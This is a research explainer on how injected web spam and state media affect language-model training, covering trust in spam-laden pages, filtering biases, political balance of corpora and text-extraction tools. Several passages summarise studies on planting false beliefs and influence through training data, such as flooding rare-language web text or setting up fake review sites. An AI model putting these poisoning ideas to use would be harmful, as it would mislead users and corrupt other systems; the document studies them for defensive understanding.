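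Another test covered 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive alone. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article on the political science website Good Authority, they report that the findings held when they repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.5.

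Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Indonesian gambling spam might meet all these conditions, but it has no political ideas to spread. A comment campaign about an election in a small country could also meet them and would have a political message. Graf and colleagues likewise suggest that planted text could saturate the web more easily in a less common language.

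The flyingpenguin blog post *State media control influences LLMs* objects that the study's criteria also fit official American narratives, such as a story about George Washington that the post considers false. If this is right, English is not a neutral point of comparison. However, the pattern in the 37-country test remained when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English. The objection also matters little for the Llama experiment, which compared versions of the same model.

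A result for the Chinese model DeepSeek Chat fits the explanation less well. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, found that the model did 40 percentage points worse in English than in Chinese. If the training data alone were responsible, the model's answers should have been at least as biased in Chinese. One possible reason, which the paper presents as speculation, is that the developer trained the model to promote Beijing's position to foreign readers. A gap between two languages could therefore come from a company's choices as well as from the web pages in the model's training data.

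## Does spam on a page make a model trust the page less?

Spam on a page probably doesn't make a model trust the page much less, but no known study has tested this directly, either by training a model on spam-filled news pages or by asking a model to rate the same page with and without spam.

"Trust" can mean two things here. During training, a model may learn more strongly from some texts than from others, so it might learn the council's vote less strongly if casino links surround the report. Later, when someone asks about the newspaper, the model may rate it as more or less reliable. A model could learn everything in the library report and still rate the newspaper as unreliable.

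### Learning facts from a corpus full of junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much less a model learns from useful text when most of its training data is junk. They generated short biographies of invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because the facts were random, they could calculate how many bits a model had stored. Models with the GPT-2 architecture stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times.

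The researchers then made seven eighths of the training text junk. This consisted of more biographies, but of people from a pool of 100 million, so most of them appeared once or not at all and the model could learn almost nothing about them. The table compares how much the models could store about the useful people with the result for 100 appearances and no junk:

| Junk in the training data | Appearances of each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
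|---|---|---|
| Varied | 100 | as little as 1/20 |
| Varied | 300 | about 1/3 |
| Varied | 600 | about 2/3 |
| Varied | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| Varied, with a marker on useful texts | 100 | about 1/2 |
| Varied, with a marker on useful texts | 300 | unchanged |
| Repetitive | 100 | unchanged |

The junk that kept repeating the biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm. Casino spam repeats a few words over and over, so it is closer to this junk than to the varied kind. Spam made up of thousands of different AI-generated articles might do more damage.

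The marker was a special token at the start of every useful biography. Nobody told the model what the token meant, but it still learned much more from the biographies that had it. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org. They note that marking the junk instead also works, although real junk comes from too many websites to share one marker.

Casino vocabulary might serve as a rough marker of this kind, because so much spam contains it. The library report would then carry the same marker as junk, even though the report is useful. The experiment included no useful texts with the junk's marker, and the junk was always in separate documents. The experiment shows that a model can learn selectively from marked texts, but not that a model would learn less from a real article with casino links above it.

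### Adding web addresses to the training text

Since 2025, researchers have tried similar markers on real web pages. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained with each page's web address in front of its text. The researchers removed the addresses towards the end of training so that the finished model could work without them. The method sped up pretraining by up to 33%, though the researchers don't know why. Putting a suitable address in a prompt also improved the finished model's results and reduced harmful output, so the model had evidently learned what kind of text goes with which address.

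In *Beyond URLs* (2025), detailed labels, such as a page's URL or a fine-grained quality score, made training faster, but coarse labels had no noticeable effect. A model given both a URL and a quality score didn't seem to use either consistently. It learned faster at first but ended up performing about as well as a model trained without labels.

Labels can also make a model worse at some tasks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tests them on artificial languages whose hidden rules the researchers knew. Models trained with labels were worse at working out a text's hidden properties from a short passage than models trained without them.

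Most training corpora don't include a page's address in the text the model trains on, so nothing links the library report to the thousands of clean articles from the same website unless the text names the newspaper. If a developer added addresses, the report would start with an address that usually comes before good journalism, followed by forty links that usually come before more spam. Nobody has tested which would influence the model more.

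A quality score could be worse for the council report than an address, because the score describes a single page rather than the whole site. If a classifier gave the hacked page a low score because of the spam links, the developer would in effect label the report as poor text.

### Learning which sources to rely on

A model can also learn on its own that some sources are more useful than others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this using two meaningless six-letter tags as the sources. The researchers gave famous people random aliases, then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each beginning with one of the tags. The training data also included questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fitted the definitions that had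 one tag, so they might describe "xyz" as a queen, and never fitted the definitions that had the other.

In a second stage, the model trained on new definitions with the same two tags, but without questions or answers. It then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones. The difference also grew when a tag matched the reliability of its definitions more consistently.

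There are two reasons for caution. The model also partly adopted the unreliable definitions, and when the researchers asked it directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain the second result, although the reliable tag did better when they combined the two training stages into one.

In this experiment, a definition counted as reliable if it helped the model predict other training texts. By that standard, casino links don't make the council report unreliable. If the council's minutes and a rival newspaper also give the vote as seven to four, the report on the hacked page helps the model predict both.

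Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked for a similar effect with more realistic cues and didn't find one. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that supported a false claim, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model adopted the claim equally strongly whether the documents attributed it to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. It adopted the claim somewhat less strongly when they replaced technical language with everyday language, but that change also made many documents more generic.

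In another test, closer to the case of spam, the researchers started with poor documents that contained leftover text such as "[Name Here]", then improved one feature at a time. Stating the claim more clearly and consistently helped a lot, while making the documents look more realistic mattered much less. A few leftovers aren't equivalent to forty casino links, but the result suggests that stray text doesn't stop a model from learning what a document says.

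However, Slocum and colleagues trained a model that was already an assistant on thousands of documents that all supported the same claim. That much repetition could easily hide a small difference in how much the model learns from each document. Models typically adopted a claim only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, whereas a local council vote might appear in two or three.

The tag experiment and the cake experiment don't necessarily contradict each other. The tags were perfectly reliable, and the model had just learned this from thousands of examples. What the model learned about a famous institution's name came only from pretraining, where both good and bad texts mention it. Casino links are probably somewhere in between as a signal of quality. They are easy to recognise and usually come with worthless text, but they also appear on genuine news pages.

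### How models rate news outlets

The current version of *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) tests nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 7,523 news websites. The researchers gave each model only a site's domain name and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if it didn't recognize the site. They compared the scores with a list that combines six sets of expert ratings.

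On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation with the experts was only 0.50. Compared with the experts' ratings, most models' ratings also favored left-leaning American outlets over right-leaning ones.

Larger models more often responded that they lacked information about a site, especially an unpopular one, while smaller models tended to make more mistakes. Five of the nine models misidentified the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website as the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam found a similar difference between larger and smaller models for the country's 20 most popular outlets. A large model might therefore give no assessment of the small-town newspaper.

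In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) also showed six models the homepages of 2,286 outlets and had them classify each outlet as reliable or unreliable. They compared the results with ratings from NewsGuard, a company that employs people to assess news sites. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets, but two of them rejected about a third of the reliable ones. They were also more likely to reject a reliable outlet if it leaned right.

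The homepage text improved the models' scores only slightly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.86 with the homepage text and 0.78 with only the domain name. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. An earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), includes the prompt, which told the models to judge "solely on the contents of the webpage". Since the models did almost as well without those contents, much of what they needed must already have been in their training data.

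For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues gave twelve models pairs of news stories that differed only in the outlet's name and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models, particularly larger ones, consistently favoured certain outlets, and those with strong preferences mostly favoured the same ones. Telling the models to ignore the source had little effect.

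Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, ran a similar test on screenshots, using models that can read images. They put the names of eight outlets above the same six articles, asked whether the source was credible, and measured how strongly a model favoured "Yes" over "No". The odds were about 560 to 1 in favour of "Yes" when the name was *The New York Times* and about 100 to 1 in favour of "No" when it was the *National Enquirer*.

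The outlet's name also outweighed warning signs in the article. When a respected outlet's name appeared above a poorly sourced version, the odds were still about five to one in favour. A layout that looked like a social media post lowered the rating but, unlike the name, didn't override the evidence in the article. None of the screenshots contained spam.

### Do the ratings depend on an outlet's own pages?

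None of these studies links a model's rating of an outlet to the condition of the outlet's website. The models must have learned the ratings in training, but their training data contains both the outlet's own articles and other people's writing about it. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models mainly summarise other people's descriptions, because their explanations often call an outlet "well-established" or "reputable". This is plausible, though a model's explanation may not show where its rating came from.

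The difficulty large models have rating unpopular sites weakly supports the same idea. A small newspaper may have published thousands of articles, but few other pages discuss its reputation. If its own articles were enough for a confident rating, large models should have less trouble with such outlets. But crawlers may collect fewer pages from unpopular sites, which could also explain the difficulty.

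Liao and Cao found that one model with about 7 billion parameters distinguished far more sharply between outlets than another of the same size. They attribute this to the models' different training data but didn't examine which pages in that data were responsible.

A hack could still affect how a model rates a newspaper if other people write about it. BuzzFeed News named several hacked websites in its investigation, and a model trained on that article could learn that these sites had carried spam. Models can use such descriptions in other contexts. In *Taken out of context* (2023), models trained on descriptions of a chatbot, with no examples of its behavior, then acted like it. A false description could presumably have the same effect. Yang and Menczer warn that someone could set up fake review websites to change how models rate news sources.

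Models can also read spam directly when they rate a live website. Loru and colleagues removed scripts, style settings and navigation menus from the homepages but kept the other text. If any of the 2,286 sites had been hacked, hidden casino links in the body of the page would probably have stayed in, and the models may have read them. The study doesn't compare hacked homepages with clean ones.

### Would a model learn less from the library report?

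Spam might make a model trust a page less if casino links have come to work like the unreliable tag. These links mostly appear on sites that contain only spam, so the model could have learned to absorb less of whatever follows them, including the vote of seven to four.

This argument assumes that the model treats a real article after the links as it would treat more spam. It also depends on the links coming first. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the tag at the end of a definition, its effect was weak on one test and absent on the other. So the casino links below the last paragraph should matter less than the ones above the headline, which fits the earlier analysis of next-token prediction.

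But the article's text soon becomes better evidence of the page's reliability than the links are. A model trained on enough hacked news pages may also have learned that real journalism can follow casino links and that such journalism agrees with other sources. This can keep the model from trusting the report less only if it can distinguish a hacked newspaper from a casino site, which seems easy once the article has begun, though perhaps not in the headline.

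A large loss therefore seems unlikely. Even tags with a perfect record had only a small effect, famous names had none in the cake experiment, and repetitive junk didn't stop models from learning useful facts. A small loss is still possible, and it would probably matter most for facts that appear on a moderate number of pages. A model is unlikely to remember a vote that only one page reports, with or without the spam, and it will probably learn one that hundreds of clean pages report.

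The newspaper's rating is even less likely to suffer if only a few of its pages are hacked. If 50 of its 5,000 articles contained casino links, 99% of its articles would be clean. Hacks can affect a much larger share of a site, as on the lifestyle blog where an intruder altered about a quarter of the posts. Even then, the model could only connect the spam with the blog if the blog's name appeared in the text or the developer had added the page addresses.

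A well-known newspaper also has a reputation that comes from thousands of other pages, so a few hacked articles should hardly change it. But if a model has read little about the small-town newspaper and is given the hacked page, the casino links could be among its few clues about how much to trust the paper.

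## Do filters that discard whole pages change which political views a model sees?

Discarding hacked pages probably does little to change the overall balance of political views in English training data. In Dolma 3, for example, removing 2% of the right-leaning documents and none of the left-leaning ones would raise the ratio of left to right from 1.77 to 1.81. The effect could be much larger in a small language, or for a town whose only newspaper has an insecure website. Nobody has counted the political articles that filters discard because of injected spam, so both claims are inferences from how the filters work and from studies of what they remove.

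Spam causes a corpus to lose an article only if the filters would have kept a clean copy. The pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested discarded more than nine in ten pages with comments even when nobody had injected anything. Many hacked articles would therefore be missing from the training data even without the spam.

### How spam can get an article rejected

An address blocklist is a list of websites, often sorted into categories such as gambling and adult content. A pipeline that uses one drops every page from a listed site. According to a 2025 report by the security firm Kaspersky, its web filter sometimes puts a harmless site, such as a law firm's or an online flower shop's, in the category "Adult content" because the site's pages contain a hidden block of links, most often to pornography or gambling.

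A hacked newspaper could be miscategorized in the same way. This is an inference, because Kaspersky's filter is meant for people browsing the web, and no known training pipeline uses it. Some developers do use blocklists, however. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a survey of 55 technical reports on language models, gives the example of Falcon, whose developers compiled a blocklist semi-automatically for its training corpus, RefinedWeb. The survey found no description of how developers filter harmful text for ten other models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

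Wrongly blocklisting a site can do more damage than the other filters' mistakes because a blocklist entry usually covers the whole site. If a newspaper is blocklisted because 50 of its 5,000 articles contain casino links, the corpus also loses the 4,950 clean ones. The spam on the hacked Indonesian pages was often gone within two days, but a site can stay on a blocklist until somebody notices the mistake.

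Banned-word filters remove individual documents. The best-known example is the filter used for C4, a public corpus built from an April 2019 crawl. Its developers removed every document that contained at least one listed word. Many of the words are sexual terms or slurs, so casino links might contain none of them. Links to pornography almost certainly would, and one listed word in a link below the library report would be enough to remove the whole page, including the report.

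A quality classifier learns from examples of good and bad text, then scores each document. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that these classifiers help mainly by removing text that looks bad, and that the text they keep doesn't necessarily resemble the good examples. They can also pick up irrelevant features, such as length. One classifier in that study tended to score shorter texts higher, apparently because its good examples were shorter than its bad ones. With such a classifier, casino links could lower the report's score both through their vocabulary and by lengthening the document.

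### An English article with Indonesian spam

Language identification can also reject the article if the spam is in another language. Suppose the library report has 400 English words and eighty casino links of three Indonesian words each. If text extraction keeps everything, 62.5% of the document's 640 words are English.

If the estimated probability of being English were simply the share of English words, the report, with its 80 links, would narrowly miss the 0.65 threshold in the pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested. It would pass with 71. C4's developers set the threshold at 0.99, which the report would miss with only two links.

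But language classifiers don't count words this way. A typical one averages the evidence from all the words and then converts the average into a probability. For two languages, a simplified version looks like this:

P(English) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − b)))

Here *a* is the share of English words, *b* is the share of Indonesian words, and *k* describes how sharply the classifier separates the two languages. With *k* = 5, chosen only for illustration, the library report gets a probability of 0.78 and passes the 0.65 threshold. It would need about 105 links to fail. With a threshold of 0.99, six links would be enough to reject it.

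The lower threshold therefore mostly catches pages with a lot of spam. Short texts are more at risk, because the same block of links makes up more of the document. A 100-word council meeting notice surrounded by the eighty links would be only 29% English and would fail under either calculation. The language of the spam can also be ambiguous. "Slot", "bonus" and "casino" are also English words, and one hidden block that Kaspersky reproduces mixes English, Arabic and Japanese.

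If the report passes, a quality classifier scores it next, and the position of the spam could matter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) examined three current classifiers that can process only 512 tokens at a time. If a developer gives such a classifier only the beginning of each document, the forty links above the headline could take up about half of those tokens, assuming two tokens per word. The classifier would then process the headline and the first few paragraphs, and the links at the bottom would not affect the score. If the links at the top were longer, the classifier might not process any of the journalism.

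fastText, a simpler classifier, averages over the whole document, so spam links would lower the score by about the same amount wherever they appeared. One filter might therefore keep an article with spam at the bottom while another rejects it.

### What two older filters removed

Researchers have studied in detail what two older filters removed, although not on hacked pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without the banned-word list. The list removed about 8% of documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the remaining ones, probably because a long text has more chances to contain a listed word.

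Dodge and colleagues then sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups contained texts on science, medicine, law and politics. The filter was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation, and the documents it removed included legislative debates about same-sex marriage.

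The list also removed text in some dialects more often than in others. It removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model identified as African American English and 32% of those it identified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The dialect model was trained on tweets and census data, so its labels are uncertain, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Removals like these can change framing even when no spam is involved. A model trained on C4 has fewer texts about same-sex marriage to learn from, and none of them contain the listed words.

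For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier to compare web pages with books, Wikipedia and pages that were popular on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. It scores each article by the estimated probability that the article is high quality.

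The researchers used 10,000 opinion pieces to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. A student's own account of losing the town library would therefore tend to score lower than a third-person article on the same subject, and much lower than an article about the presidential election.

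Newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher, though each effect was small. Scores were one point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the urban share of the population was 14 percentage points higher. Together, the school and area features explained only about 14% of the variation between newspapers. Newspapers in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher, but that comparison doesn't adjust for wealth and education.

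The filter's scores didn't reflect accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues compared the scores of about 9,900 articles from news outlets with high factuality ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones, and found no significant difference (p = 0.085). With so many articles, a large difference would have been obvious. A filter like this could therefore discard an accurate report because of its casino links and keep a false story from a website without spam.

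The filter missed other kinds of quality besides accuracy. In a test on 12,100 English exam essays, the question a candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the essay's grade did.

### What newer classifiers reward

Developers have since changed how they select text, but researchers still study C4's word list. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested the list and three other filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people.

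Two annotators judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this isn't the error rate for web text in general. The result still suggests that the filters remove a lot of text that people would find acceptable, including text on politically disputed subjects.

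Many recent corpora use classifiers that score how educational a page is. Developers have a large language model rate sample pages, usually from 0 to 5, then train a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. To test how much these scores depend on style, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages to look like Wikipedia articles while keeping the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With a cut-off of 3, about 6% of the pages (7% according to the paper's abstract) passed only after the rewrite.

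The scores also varied by subject, with science among the highest. A filter might therefore discard a resident's description of what the library meant to the neighbourhood but keep an encyclopedic summary of its closure. The model would still learn that the library had closed, but from fewer texts written by people who used it.

Another widely used classifier comes from DCLM, a project that compares ways of choosing training data. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the examples of good text used to train it are mostly instructions with answers and popular replies from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The bad examples are random web pages. News articles are common among random web pages and rare in collections of questions and answers, so the classifier could learn to treat news as low-quality text.

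*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) offers some evidence of this. It describes a classifier, trained on the same kinds of examples, that gave many well-written texts a 0% probability of being high quality, particularly those resembling news articles. It gave some obvious nonsense 100%. The paper gives examples but no error rates, so it isn't clear how many news articles such a filter would discard.

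GPT-3's classifier and this one could therefore treat the same political article quite differently. Because Reddit users share a lot of mainstream news, GPT-3's good examples included many articles from outlets such as the BBC and *The New York Times*. The choice of good examples may well affect more political articles than injected spam does.

The choice of filter also affects which people appear in the data. When Stranisci and Hardmeier applied several filters to web text that mentioned named people, C4's word list removed 2% to 4% of the sentences, one quality filter removed 11% to 17%, and another removed 33% to 45%, depending on the people's gender and origin. The word list removed a larger share of the mentions of women, while the two quality filters removed a larger share of the mentions of men. None of these studies of newer classifiers compares left- and right-leaning text.

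### The political balance of training corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimated how much left- and right-leaning text the corpora themselves contain. They randomly sampled English documents from four pretraining corpora and had two language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the current version of the study, an average of 5.4% of the documents are politically engaged, meaning they lean left or right.

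The researchers also compared each corpus with a model trained on it. The last column of the table gives the correlation between their positions on eight policy issues, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets:

| Corpus | Politically engaged | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 6.0% | 1.77 | 0.92 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Dolmino 3 | 4.9% | 1.66 | 0.91 (0.59 to 0.98) |
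| RefinedWeb | 4.5% | 2.27 | 0.88 (0.46 to 0.98) |
| The Pile | 6.2% | 2.55 | 0.66 (−0.09 to 0.93) |

Dolmino 3 is a smaller corpus that Olmo 3's developers used late in pretraining.

The true ratios could be higher. In a test on news articles, the labelling method found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Correcting Dolma 3's ratio for this difference alone would raise it from 1.77 to about 2.25. This correction is rough because most web documents aren't news and the method performed better on a small sample of general web text.

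As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 well-known American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets accounted for 1.09% of Dolma 3 and right-leaning ones for 0.20%. This is consistent with the earlier finding, but the list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, which may explain part of the gap.

The study describes RefinedWeb and The Pile as its least curated corpora, and they have the highest ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text. If filtering mainly removed right-leaning text, the more heavily filtered corpora should have the higher ratios. But the corpora also differ in their sources and dates, so this is weak evidence about filters. A better test would label the same web pages before and after filtering.

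### What a correlation over eight issues can show

The eight issues include migration, environmental protection and law and order. For each issue, Ceron and colleagues calculated a corpus's stance from the number of documents that support a policy (S) and the number that oppose it (O):

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

A stance of 1 means that every document with a position supports the policy, and −1 means that every such document opposes it. The researchers measured the models' stances by asking the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They varied the wording and repeated the questions, collecting 2,160 answers for each statement.

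Across seven pairs of datasets and models, including later training stages, the average correlation was 0.88, but each correlation is based on only eight points, so the intervals are wide. For RefinedWeb and the model trained on it, Falcon 2, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. For The Pile and its model, Pythia, the interval includes zero, which the researchers attribute to Pythia's many invalid answers.

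It is also hard to tell whether a model got its stances from its own corpus, because the stances of the four pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other. A model trained on one of them would probably match the other three almost as well.

Much of the correlation may reflect a general lean to the left. The study counts four of the eight policies as left-leaning and four as right-leaning. On balance, RefinedWeb's documents support all four left-leaning policies and oppose all four right-leaning ones. Based on the document counts in the paper, a model that always agreed with the left-leaning policies and always disagreed with the right-leaning ones would have stances that correlate at 0.91 with RefinedWeb's, compared with 0.88 for Falcon 2, which was trained on that corpus.

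The results therefore support the broad claim that both the corpora and the models lean left on most of these issues. They don't show that a slightly different mix of documents would produce slightly different answers. Ceron and colleagues themselves call the relationship associative, not causal. Waight and colleagues' experiment training Llama 2 on Chinese state media is better evidence of a causal effect, but it used thousands of similar documents in a row.

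### How much would losing 2% change?

The sample from Dolma 3 contains 18,196 left-leaning documents and 10,260 right-leaning ones. If filters removed a share *l* of the first group and a share *r* of the second because of injected spam, the new ratio would be:

ratio = 18,196 × (1 − l) / (10,260 × (1 − r))

If hacking affected both sides equally, the ratio would stay at 1.77 however many documents the corpus lost. The table shows what would happen if only right-leaning documents disappeared:

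| Right-leaning documents lost | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.77 |
| 2% | 1.81 |
| 5% | 1.87 |
| 10% | 1.97 |
| 22% | 2.27 |

The study's 95% confidence interval for Dolma 3 is 1.73 to 1.82, so a loss of 2% would stay within its margin of error. A change that small could still be real, but the study couldn't reliably detect it even with a sample of almost 474,000 documents. The loss would lower the right-leaning share of politically engaged documents from 36.1% to 35.6%. If a model expressed left- and right-leaning views in these proportions, about one political answer in 200 would change.

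Even 2% is a pessimistic assumption. Filters that judge single documents would have to reject 2% of right-leaning pages because of spam, and no left-leaning pages for that reason. Losses of 3% on the right and 1% on the left would again give a ratio of about 1.81. Matching RefinedWeb's ratio would require a one-sided loss of 22%, and RefinedWeb's stances still closely resemble Dolma 3's.

A similar calculation works for framing. Suppose 1,000 documents discuss library closures, and 700 focus on budgets while 300 focus on the people who use the libraries. If filters removed 10% of the second group and none of the first, the second group's share would fall from 30% to 27.8%. A model that started its answers in the same proportions would begin with library users slightly less often. Few people would notice the shift, although it would affect everyone who asked about the closures.

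### Where the loss could matter

The calculation changes if hacks are concentrated on a few kinds of websites. Kaspersky suggests that attackers may turn to smaller sites with weaker protection because administrators of popular sites usually follow security rules. Hidden links can also get onto a site without a break-in, for example when the owner uses a pirated template to save money. Both would put a poor local newspaper at greater risk than a national one.

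However, Kaspersky gives no figures for this, and links on popular sites are worth more to spammers. The counts of hacked sites from BuzzFeed News, Zagi and colleagues and others don't compare large and small newspapers or left- and right-leaning ones. They do show that government and university websites are often hacked, at least in Brazil and Indonesia. Filters might therefore remove more official documents than journalism in some countries.

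The effect of discarding a page also depends on how many clean copies of its text exist elsewhere. A national newspaper's article on library funding may appear on dozens of other websites through a news agency, so the corpus loses almost nothing if a filter discards one hacked copy. The small-town newspaper may be the only source that quotes the two councillors and describes the protest, in which case discarding its page removes those details from the corpus.

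A similar problem could arise in languages with few news websites. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 political documents in such a language, 240 from state media and 760 from independent outlets. If filters removed a quarter of the independent documents because of spam, the state's share would rise from 24% to about 30%. If filters instead removed half of the state's documents because government sites had poor security, its share would fall to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but either change would be many times larger than the half-point shift in Dolma 3.

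Language identification adds to the risk. Dodge and colleagues note that it works especially well for English, so spam in another language may be more likely to cause a page to be rejected if the page is in a less widely spoken language.

The most serious loss would come from a blocklist. If one website published most of the opposition's journalism in a language, wrongly listing that site under "gambling" could remove nearly all of that journalism, including articles that never contained any spam.

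## Can the spam be cut out and the article kept?

The spam can often be cut out, depending on what it looks like. Blocks of casino links around an article are the easiest to remove, because several tools look for text that consists mostly of links or short lines. Half a sentence inserted into a paragraph, or a fluent comment about a politician, would get past nearly all of them. Some pipelines also discard the whole article if they find too many bad lines in it. Developers built these methods to remove menus, cookie notices and other clutter, and there seems to be no published test of them on hacked pages.

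### Separating the article from the rest of the page

Spam can first be removed during text extraction. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three common extraction tools. One, jusText, divides a page into blocks and scores each by its length, its share of common words such as "the", and how much of its text is inside links. A block of forty casino links should fail the last two tests, while the paragraphs of the library report should pass. But jusText also tends to remove tables, so it could delete a table showing how each councillor voted. It would probably keep a single rehab advert in the middle of a paragraph, as in the *Spacing* article.

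Resiliparse, which let through 71.9% of the injected comments in the pipeline test, uses simpler rules about HTML tags and runs much faster. Trafilatura has more elaborate rules and can fall back on jusText. It is designed to keep more kinds of content than jusText does, including lists and comments.

Li and colleagues ran all three tools on the same pages and then applied the same filters from DCLM. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters passed with more than one tool. Combining the three sets gave 46% more text than Resiliparse alone, or 71% more with looser filter settings for the other two tools. Models trained on the combined text did about as well on benchmarks as models trained on Resiliparse's text alone.

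This could help with hacked pages. If Resiliparse keeps the casino links, the filters might reject its version of the library report but accept the cleaner one from jusText. But when several versions of a page pass, one variant of the method gives priority to Resiliparse's because it usually yields more text, and on a hacked page that could well be the version with the spam.

The choice of tool can also affect how much of a particular newspaper enters the corpus. For about 27% of the websites with at least 50 surviving pages, a single tool supplied at least 60% of those pages.

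A stricter tool may produce better text. *FLUX* compares Trafilatura with Resiliparse on 10,000 archive files. Trafilatura extracted 35.5 billion English tokens and Resiliparse 54.6 billion, but small models trained on Trafilatura's text averaged 43.3% across nine benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for those trained on Resiliparse's. Trafilatura also took about seven times as long. Li and colleagues found no consistent difference between the tools, perhaps because their filtering before training removed much of the clutter that Resiliparse had kept.

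### Extractors that use language models

Newer extractors use a language model to decide which parts of a page belong to the article. *Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that labels each block of a page "main" or "other". Software then copies the main blocks from the original page, so the model can't invent text. *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction* (2025) describes a similar method, in which software numbers the parts of a page and a small model returns the ranges to keep. For the library page, that could be a single range from the headline to the last paragraph.

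Liu and colleagues tested Dripper on 7,809 pages on which people had marked the main content. The F1 score measures how well the extracted text matches theirs, based on sequences of five words:

| Extractor | F1, all pages | F1, hard pages |
|---|---|---|
| ReaderLM-v2 | 0.228 | 0.141 |
| jusText | 0.478 | 0.401 |
| Resiliparse | 0.629 | 0.539 |
| Trafilatura | 0.640 | 0.547 |
| magic-html | 0.714 | 0.643 |
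| Dripper | 0.878 | 0.831 |
| GPT-5 | 0.902 | 0.864 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.910 | 0.877 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled blocks in the same way as Dripper. ReaderLM-v2, which also uses a language model, instead writes out the page's text itself and often produces repetitions or stray HTML. Scores also vary a little with the output format. Trafilatura's ranged from 0.609 to 0.640.

Dripper's advantage was much smaller on an older collection of test pages, where it scored 0.816 and Trafilatura 0.783. A model trained on text from Dripper averaged 50.8% on 13 benchmarks, and one trained on text from Trafilatura averaged 49.7%.

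F1 combines two errors that matter differently here. In the library example, with 400 words of journalism and 240 of casino links, and counting single words for simplicity, a tool that keeps everything has a precision of 400/640, or 0.625, and a recall of 1:

F1 = 2 × (0.625 × 1) / (0.625 + 1) = 0.77

A tool that removes all the spam but loses 150 words of the report has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.625, which gives the same F1. The scores therefore don't show whether Dripper would keep casino links or cut article text.

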